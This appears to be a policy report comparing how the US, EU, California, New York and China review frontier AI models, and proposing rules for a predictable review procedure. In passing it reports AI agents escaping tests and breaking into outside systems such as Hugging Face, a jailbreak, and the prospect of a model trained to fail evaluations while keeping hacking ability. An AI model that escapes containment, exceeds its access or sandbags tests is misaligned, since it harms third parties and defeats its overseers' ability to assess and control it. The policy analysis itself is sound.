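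The second ground is an exemption for privileged material, including internal deliberations. Courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide a policy they have already adopted, and the White House announced in August that the framework was complete. The government's best reply would be that the document is still changing. Forlini did describe the version that companies reviewed on 4 August as a draft.

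The government identified only one record about the system's legal authority, and it withheld that too. The record is a draft executive order dated 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final one. If officials prepared a fuller legal analysis after the signing, it does not appear in the index.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions by 6 November, and there seems to have been none since. Until a judge rules, developers that attended the meetings know the government's procedure, but their smaller competitors may not.

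### Is this licensing under another name?

Critics call the system de facto licensing, meaning that firms cannot in practice refuse a nominally voluntary review. Conner made the fullest case for this view in his article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. In his account, the government now determines what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one.

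Conner's main evidence is the sequence of events in June. The government promised a voluntary system on 2 June and restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June, and OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 on 26 June. He argues that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic, and that the export controls therefore act as an implicit threat to every later developer.

Conner also worries about abuse. Without public rules, he writes, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but such favouritism would be hard to detect because outsiders would have no published criteria against which to compare a decision.

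The criticism comes from the right as well as from Democrats. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued on 26 June that the order had established an involuntary preapproval regime. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained to Politico of an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models and said the government had not hired the experts it needed.

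Law firms have given clients similar advice in milder terms. Ropes & Gray described the order as a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. The analysis on Mondaq suggested that taking part may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that declines could face national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

The GPT-5.6 episode proves that officials can influence a release, but it does not prove that they forced OpenAI to comply. Altman's post shows that the company would have preferred an open launch, but it may still have agreed for ordinary business reasons, such as keeping good relations with a large customer or avoiding blame if someone misused the model. No report has described an explicit threat.

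Anthropic's experience on 12 June is better evidence of whether firms can refuse. Officials asked the company to withdraw Fable 5, it argued with them, and within hours it received an enforceable order. But Fable 5 was already on sale and someone had reported a jailbreak, so the case doesn't show what would happen to a company that declined to submit an unreleased model for testing. Kessler came close to answering that question in July, when he warned that his bureau had tools to restrict such a company's models.

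No company seems to have tested the warning by openly refusing. A firm might be able to refuse without consequences if its model were well behind the frontier, or if a court agreed that Commerce cannot control remote access to a model. The developer of a leading model would risk weeks of lost sales by refusing.

A company would also struggle to challenge an informal request in court. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets judges review only an agency's final action, and a phone call asking for a delay may not qualify. The company could instead sue under the First Amendment. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed the NRA to sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the group because of its views. A developer could use that precedent if officials were punishing it for its opinions. If officials were only worried about hacking,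 the developer would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech.

Developers could fare better under a formal licensing system than under the present one. An applicant for a licence can usually find out what it has to prove, and can often appeal against a refusal. OpenAI waited 12 days without any published standard, deadline or right of appeal.

### The case for voluntary review

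Defenders of voluntary review can point out that the government could not lawfully impose a general permit system by executive order. Just Security analyzed the order and concluded that the administration would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. It predicted that courts would quickly block any permit scheme without plausible statutory backing. The administration therefore needed the firms' agreement to test all the leading models in 2026.

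Congress had not passed a law on security evaluations of AI models. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that one bill would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and that a discussion draft covered security testing of frontier models. Meanwhile, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by agreement.

Speed matters because models change quickly. The government took two months to write its framework. The bill to give Commerce power over remote access passed the House in January 2026 and was still in a Senate committee in August, long enough for a developer to release several models.

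A voluntary system is also easier to change. If a new model saturates the NSA's benchmarks, officials can replace the tests without asking Congress to amend a definition. They can ask for a short delay for one model and none for another, whereas a statute might impose the same waiting period on every model.

Secrecy can also make cooperation easier, because developers are more likely to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if they trust the testers to keep its weaknesses private. According to the international law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the administration says it aims to balance American leadership in AI against growing concern about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

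The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a government that can block a model might demand changes to the model's opinions before approving it. Under a voluntary system, a developer can refuse such a demand. The institute recommended relying on CAISI, which already tested models before deployment, instead of creating coercive powers.

This is a good argument for CAISI's agreements as they worked in May, when officials were not using the reviews to block releases. It is a weaker defence of the system after June, because its value depends on developers being able to withdraw. The government could also keep the system fast and flexible without hidden rules, by publishing seven pages of procedure and revising them whenever it liked.

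A system of evaluations can't easily be both voluntary and reliable. If firms really can refuse, the most reckless developer may be the one that does, and the government will have no test results for the model it most needs to examine. If they cannot, the government has the main power of a licensing agency without the duties that usually accompany it.

The order may be a step towards a formal system. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that section 3(c) ruled out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, yet the same section created a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, which such an agency would need. A later Congress could attach legal duties to that benchmark, but would first have to decide how developers could contest a classified score.

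### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, though the White House's December announcement named SpaceX instead of xAI. Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, is not one of the six.

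The accord is two pages long and relies on companies and their auditors instead of government testers. Each company should:

- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that they do not break into systems in unintended ways;
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds;
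- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the reports.

The accord covers biological and chemical dangers, which the June order's benchmarks leave out. Its signatories were also responding to recent failures at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which had all disclosed that their models reached outside systems during tests.

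The accord originally had no deadlines. After the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December, the White House published some, which Stan (2026) set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
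| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum company standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check compliance |

These deadlines are easier to meet than they look. A company can meet the second by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The audit may also start before the minimum standards are set, since those are due a month later. Each company only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting.

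Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, argued in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord has a loophole because it doesn't specify who audits the auditors. Schellman sells accredited audits of this kind, so it would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. The concern is still reasonable, because a developer that picks and pays its own auditor can avoid a demanding one.

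The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it to reporters as "morally binding", Mascellino reported. Trump also said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed, however, that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

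A company that broke the accord might face consequences under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026), the commentator Markus Brinsa argued that the commission could use voluntary safety statements as evidence. This would work best against a company that lied outright, for example by announcing an audit that never took place. Punishing a company for hiring a lenient auditor or quietly missing a deadline would be much harder.

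Firms could also face informal pressure. Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, wrote the Pentagon memo that called Anthropic a supply chain risk. So Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to tell the task force that it will miss a deadline, even though no law requires it to meet one.

### How Britain's institute differs

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament created it or gave it power to demand access to a model. Ministers said in 2024 that they planned to make companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and give the institute more independence from the department. No such law appears to be in force in 2026, so a developer can still refuse access without breaking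 British law.

The institute's formal powers are therefore much like CAISI's, but in practice developers have less reason to fear it. The institute does not choose a model's early customers or approve its release, and the British government does not seem to have issued an order against a model after one of the institute's tests. Most leading developers are also American, so British ministers have less influence over them than the White House does.

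The institute has nonetheless obtained access to some of the most capable American models, including Mythos Preview, and published detailed results about them. This suggests that developers will cooperate without being threatened, at least while they value the testers' expertise. It doesn't show that they would keep cooperating if the institute's findings regularly delayed their products.

British testing also depends on US government decisions. The June export controls, for example, shut the institute out of Fable 5. Conner says it is an open question whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company that wants British testers to examine a new model could have to wait for American officials to agree.

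## What do laws already in force require?

The European Union can demand access to a frontier model, test it and make its developer withdraw it. EU law also sets out how the developer may respond. California relies on disclosure, as New York will from 1 January 2027, and neither state requires government approval before release. China requires many AI services to undergo a security assessment before they launch to the public. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate a company under consumer-protection law after a release.

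| Law | Who can demand evidence, and on what grounds | What the developer can contest | Sanctions | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, to check compliance or investigate a serious risk | The grounds for a measure, normally before it takes effect; fines in court | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; restriction or recall | No general duty to publish test results |
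| California's SB 53 | No agency can order a test; developers describe their own | A penalty, in court | Up to $1 million per violation | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
| New York's RAISE Act | No agency can order a test; developers describe their own | A penalty, in court | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Safety frameworks and an annual state report |
| China's generative AI rules | The internet regulator, before public launch | No appeal specific to these rules | Refusal to register a service; suspension | A list of registered services |
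| US consumer-protection law | The FTC, if it suspects unfair or deceptive conduct | The scope of a demand, then the charges | Binding orders; fines mainly for breaking them | Complaints and settlements |

### The European Union's powers, step by step

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which include nearly all large language models. It puts extra duties on developers of the most capable ones, which it classes as having "systemic risk" based mainly on the computing power used to train them. These developers must test their models, including by attacking the safeguards, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The relevant risks include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over a model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency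 requirements*.

The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the enforcement powers took effect a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 face full enforcement only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out too late to qualify for that delay.

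A case can start with the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. A simple majority of the panel's members must approve it, which means at least 31 votes on a full panel (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*). The Commission can also open an inquiry without an alert.

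Next, the Commission can request documents under Article 91, but each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. The Commission must therefore explain more to request a document than US officials explained, by Anthropic's account, before restricting its models.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough to show whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and must give reasons for any request for access.

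In July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. Otherwise, in a test of safeguards, the developer could read the testers' prompts and block only those prompts.

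The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must check whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, and the model's developer can object in writing to an expert's independence or competence. Under the voluntary system, American developers have no comparable right to challenge the people who assess their models.

Article 93 then lets the Commission tell a developer to meet its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

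Oddly, the article sets a stricter evidence standard for the milder remedy. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. A restriction or recall need only meet the general condition of being "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for an order to reduce a risk. No court has yet ruled on this.

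A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June resemble such commitments, but nobody has explained what legal force they have. In Europe, the Commission could have made them binding by a formal decision, and if the company then broke them, it could reopen any fining proceedings it had closed.

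Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Offences include refusing access for an evaluation and giving misleading answers.

#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not change these powers over models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. ChatGPT is one example, since OpenAI makes both the product and the model.

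For such systems, the amended law published on EUR-Lex lets officials inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and impose daily penalties until it cooperates. If the Commission were worried about Claude's hacking abilities, it would still mainly use the articles on models, because the Act places fewer requirements on a general chatbot than on the model behind it.

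### What a developer can contest in Europe

Several of a developer's procedural rights under the AI Act come from an older law on product safety, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains. Article 18 of that law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), requires officials to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company what remedies it has. Officials must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. In an emergency they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

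If the Commission had received Amazon's report about Fable 5 in September 2026, Anthropic would ordinarily have had two weeks to reply. By contrast, Anthropic says the US government gave it 90 minutes to shut down both models. If Commission officials had thought the danger too urgent to wait for a reply, they could have restricted Fable 5 at once, but they would still have had to state their grounds that day and hear Anthropic soon afterwards.

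The July rules add an emergency power that lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission can use it if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a "prima facie" finding that the developer has broken the Act. Prima facie evidence is enough to support a finding if nobody rebuts it, so this is a fairly low standard of proof.

But this standard is for proving a breach of the law, and a jailbreak is not automatically a breach. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks, but it does not require safeguards that nobody can bypass. In the Fable 5 case, officials would have needed some sign that Anthropic had tested the model inadequately or failed to act on what it learned.

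A company could also dispute whether this emergency power is lawful. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, but the articles on those subjects do not mention interim bans. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the July rules only set out a fast procedure for doing so. The rules set no maximum length for an interim ban, so a company under one would have a good reason to go to court.

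Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted if they agree not to show it to their client. Neither the developer nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal papers.

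This arrangement partly solves a problem American courts also face, which is how to let a company answer evidence it cannot safely see. An independent security expert could check the details of a jailbreak and tell the judges or the Commission that the test was flawed, while the method stayed secret. But the July rules grant this access in proceedings that may lead to a fine, so a developer facing only a recall would have to rely on the general right under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to see its own file.

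The courts also have more power over fines than over recalls, though a recall could easily cost a frontier developer more. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine after reconsidering the whole case. If a company challenged a recall, judges would check whether the decision was legal and properly reasoned, and they usually allow the Commission some discretion on difficult technical questions.

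### How the EU has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU. MLex reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, and the Commission did not name the recipients, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

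The office titled each letter a "simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones and says that developers "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, so a developer would be unwise to treat the letter as optional.

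The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the letters as the first use of the new powers. It also linked to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act.

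*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office had first reviewed documents the companies supplied voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which cites Euronews.

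Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing of a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI's agent escaped during a test. The Commission could reply that developers of the most capable models must also reduce risks that arise from development. A dispute about those two provisions may determine how much of a laboratory's work European regulators can examine before a launch.

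In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers, so nobody knows how its safeguards would work in such a case.

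### California and New York rely on disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply only to the largest developers. Each must publish a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, tests for them, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year.

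When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed. No official has to read the summary before the model's release.

The developer largely chooses its own standard. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that gives novices significant help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both then release such a model, California has a much better case against the first. But the law creates a record that customers and journalists can compare, which may discourage empty promises.

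Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are confidential, and from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the model's behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack physically injured nobody, so a developer could argue that a similar attack need not be reported.

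Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. A large developer could therefore treat a Californian penalty as a minor expense, though a public lawsuit might harm it more.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties to publish a framework and report incidents. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California allows. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish an annual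 report.

Even the original ban would not have required developers to ask permission. A company would have judged the risk itself and faced a lawsuit if the state disagreed. The amended law gives New York less power over a dangerous model, but developers do not have to guess what a court would later call unreasonable.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53. The study describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Because companies know most about their models, the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Government bodies then need enough information and skill to check what the companies say.

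According to the study, how well this works will depend on choices such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. The study also says California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These gaps are substantial, and SB 53 does not yet fully achieve its aim of "trust but verify", because the state cannot order a test and must verify most claims from documents the companies wrote.

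Some of the people involved in the study have since moved to organisations affected by the law. One contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. They know the subject well, but they also have a stake in it. According to the study, SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, so California's early choices may matter well beyond the state.

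### China's pass marks

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require a company to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most general chatbots. The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

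A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has specified the assessment since November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but a company that ignored it would have difficulty registering. It sets numerical pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, reviewed by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
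| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last two rows work together because a model that refused everything would pass the refusal test but fail the test on ordinary questions. American and European law have no comparable published limit on excessive caution, though defenders complained about this problem when Fable 5 returned with stricter filters.

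Sampling error makes the 95% threshold less exact than it looks. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions overall should fail, but it would pass about one time in ten on a random sample of 300. A developer that could repeat the test with new questions would probably pass before long.

Officials also have wide discretion because they decide what "acceptable" means. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. Some are fairly concrete, such as revealing personal information, but others are less so, such as harming the country's image or violating "core socialist values". Two assessors could apply the same 90% pass mark to the same 1,000 answers and reach opposite results if they disagreed about which answers were harmful.

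The regulator can also test a model with its own questions. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Chinese AI company that had failed its first review and was not clearly told why. The company asked competitors what they had done, adjusted its model by guesswork and passed on the second attempt, after months. The national standard, which is newer than that case, should make preparation easier, but it does not require the regulator to explain a refusal.

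The government publishes a list of registered services, which had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. It does not publish the scores or the applications it turned down. The measures include no appeal process, so a company contesting a refusal would have to rely on general administrative law against the regulator that also supervises its other products.

China's assessment also mainly covers what a model says. A system could pass by refusing political questions and still be very good at writing exploits. The standard is therefore more useful as an example of how to publish a threshold than as a test for the dangers behind the June dispute.

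### An older American power

American agencies can also act under laws that do not mention AI. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

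The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them, such as whether a company tests its models as it says. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Officials therefore have to weigh much the same harms and benefits as in any decision to restrict a model, but they must show that the harm falls on consumers.

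A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel a demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to persuade a court to enforce the demand. To stop a practice, the FTC must prove its case, either directly in court or before its own administrative judge, with a later appeal to the courts. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can impose an order and seek fines if the company violates that order.

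This process gives a company far more opportunity to reply than the June export order did. It is also much slower and poorly suited to a model that is dangerous mainly because criminals or foreign spies might use it. The investigation may still influence developers before anyone proves a violation. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models.

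### What a statute adds

The European law makes the biggest practical difference when a company stops cooperating. The European Commission still prefers informal talks, which *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "a first tool of choice". But when OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents fell short, the Commission could send requests backed by fines. In the same position, CAISI would have had to keep asking or leave the matter to an agency with a different power, such as export control.

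European law also requires officials to state the purpose of any request for access to a model and the exact grounds for any restriction. A court could later compare those reasons with the evidence.

The Commission may not have enough staff to use its legal powers. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in the year. The Omnibus requires the office to have "adequate resources" but sets no number. Officials who have the right to inspect a model's weights may still need the developer to explain them.

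A statute also does not ensure that the public sees the evidence. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish certain decisions about AI systems, but the articles on models contain no similar duty. The Commission does not seem to have published a technical evaluation of any frontier model, whereas CAISI, which has no power to compel a developer, published a 21-page report on GLM-5.2.

None of these laws states how likely a danger must be before officials may restrict a model. The European phrase "serious and substantiated concern" excludes mere suspicion, but it could describe a 10% or a 60% chance of disaster. The Chinese standard has exact percentages, but they measure how often a model gives answers that officials accept, not how likely it is to cause serious harm.

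## What would a predictable procedure contain?

Under a predictable procedure, a developer would know in advance which abilities bring a model under review, how long the review can last, what officials may decide, and how to contest the decision. American officials already follow rules of this kind when they review encryption products and foreign investments, although both involve secrets. Several proposals before Congress include some of these elements for AI models, but none seems to include them all, and none had become law by early December 2026.

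### What people asked for

When Anthropic shut down its two models on 12 June, it asked for a statutory process that would be fair, clear and based on technical facts. It had published its own draft of such a process two days earlier, so the demand predated the order.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argued that the administration's sudden changes of direction were "no way to exercise state power". It also contrasted the order with a presidential memorandum from a week earlier, which had said that no company should be able to cut off an AI system that American forces depend on. The order made Anthropic cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems.

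Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, turned the complaint into a test. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out:

1. what makes a model subject to review;
2. how long the review can last, and what happens when time runs out;
3. who gets early access to the model, and by what criteria;
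4. what a developer can do if it thinks a decision is wrong;
5. what the public will learn, and when.

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. The five questions are meant to limit officials' discretion in doing so.

Advocacy groups were more worried about the companies' discretion. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. Their letter does not mention deadlines, written reasons or appeals.

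The two sets of demands are compatible, and each depends on the other. A regulator will struggle to enforce in court a standard it never wrote down, and a right to written reasons is of little use if the regulator has no power to decide.

### A published trigger

De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether officials will review it. The government would publish simple screening criteria, such as an amount of computing power or a list of abilities, and keep the detailed tests classified. If a model met these criteria, testers would judge how dangerous it was.

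Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but De Mooy lists several ways a threshold based on it can mislead. A company can stay just under the threshold, better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing, and further training can make a finished model more dangerous without pushing it over. De Mooy would therefore combine the threshold with tests of dangerous abilities, checks after significant retraining, and attention to how the company releases the model.

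*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, proposes a scale of hazard levels for AI instead of a single threshold, modeled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. Within six months, federal agencies would publish levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards for each level. A developer would then know whether the rules apply and what it has to do.

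One objection to publishing a threshold is that companies will design models to score just below it. Something similar happened with encryption in the 1990s. US rules made it much easier to export software with short, 40-bit keys, so Netscape made an international version of its web browser with weaker encryption. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of its keys in about eight days.

But Netscape kept strong encryption in the country, as the rules intended. If an AI company makes its model worse at hacking to avoid a review, officials also get much of what they wanted. The dangerous kind of gaming is training a model to fail the tests while it keeps the ability to hack. Testers can make that harder by keeping their questions secret and changing them often. The law could also let officials review a model that falls below the threshold if they give written reasons, though this would make the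 system somewhat less predictable.

Another objection is that AI changes faster than officials can write rules. In his 10 June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warned that AI could be transformed in the several years Congress can take to act. Settling definitions causes delays even after a law passes. In 2022 Congress told critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology.

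However, much of a good procedure does not go out of date. A 30-day limit or a right to written reasons works as well for next year's model as for this year's. Congress could put those rules in the statute and let an agency update the thresholds. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) recommends reviewing the criteria at least once a year.

Khan points out that an agency normally has to propose a change to a binding rule, take comments and explain its decision. This process is slow, but it makes it harder for the companies with the most technical knowledge to steer changes in private. An agency can skip the comment period for good cause, which might cover a sudden jump in a model's abilities.

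### A clock with a default

A time limit is of little use unless everyone knows when it starts. De Mooy wrote that the limited release of GPT-5.6 had left undefined when the review started, what grounds would justify extending it, and what would happen if time ran out. The best starting point is probably the day the agency has working access to the model and a complete set of documents. If the clock started earlier, a developer could use up the time by delaying access. The agency should have at most a few days to say what is missing, because otherwise it could postpone the start indefinitely.

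Foreign-investment reviews have worked roughly this way for years. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the group of agencies in the *Ralls* case, has 45 days for a first review after it accepts a company's filing. It then has 45 more for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide. These deadlines are public, even though the committee uses classified intelligence.

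A company that is about to run out of time can extend the limits by withdrawing its filing and submitting it again. In September 2024 the committee let Nippon Steel do this with its bid for U.S. Steel, which moved the decision past the presidential election. An AI statute would need to cap the number of resubmissions, since a model can become obsolete during a few extra months of review.

De Mooy and OpenAI both want release to be the default. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June, would eventually require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

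Khan objects that this rule would work least well when CAISI had the most models to test. Suppose CAISI has two testing teams, each of which needs 20 days per model, and six companies submit one model each on the same day. The teams will finish testing two models by day 20, four by day 40 and all six by day 60. If every company may release its model after 30 days, CAISI will have finished testing two models, be halfway through two more and not have started the last two.

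One 15-day extension, close to what Khan suggests, would let the teams finish four. With no deadline, the last two companies would wait 60 days. The choice of default therefore matters much more when the agency is short of staff. Under drug law, the regulator's silence has not counted as permission since 1962.

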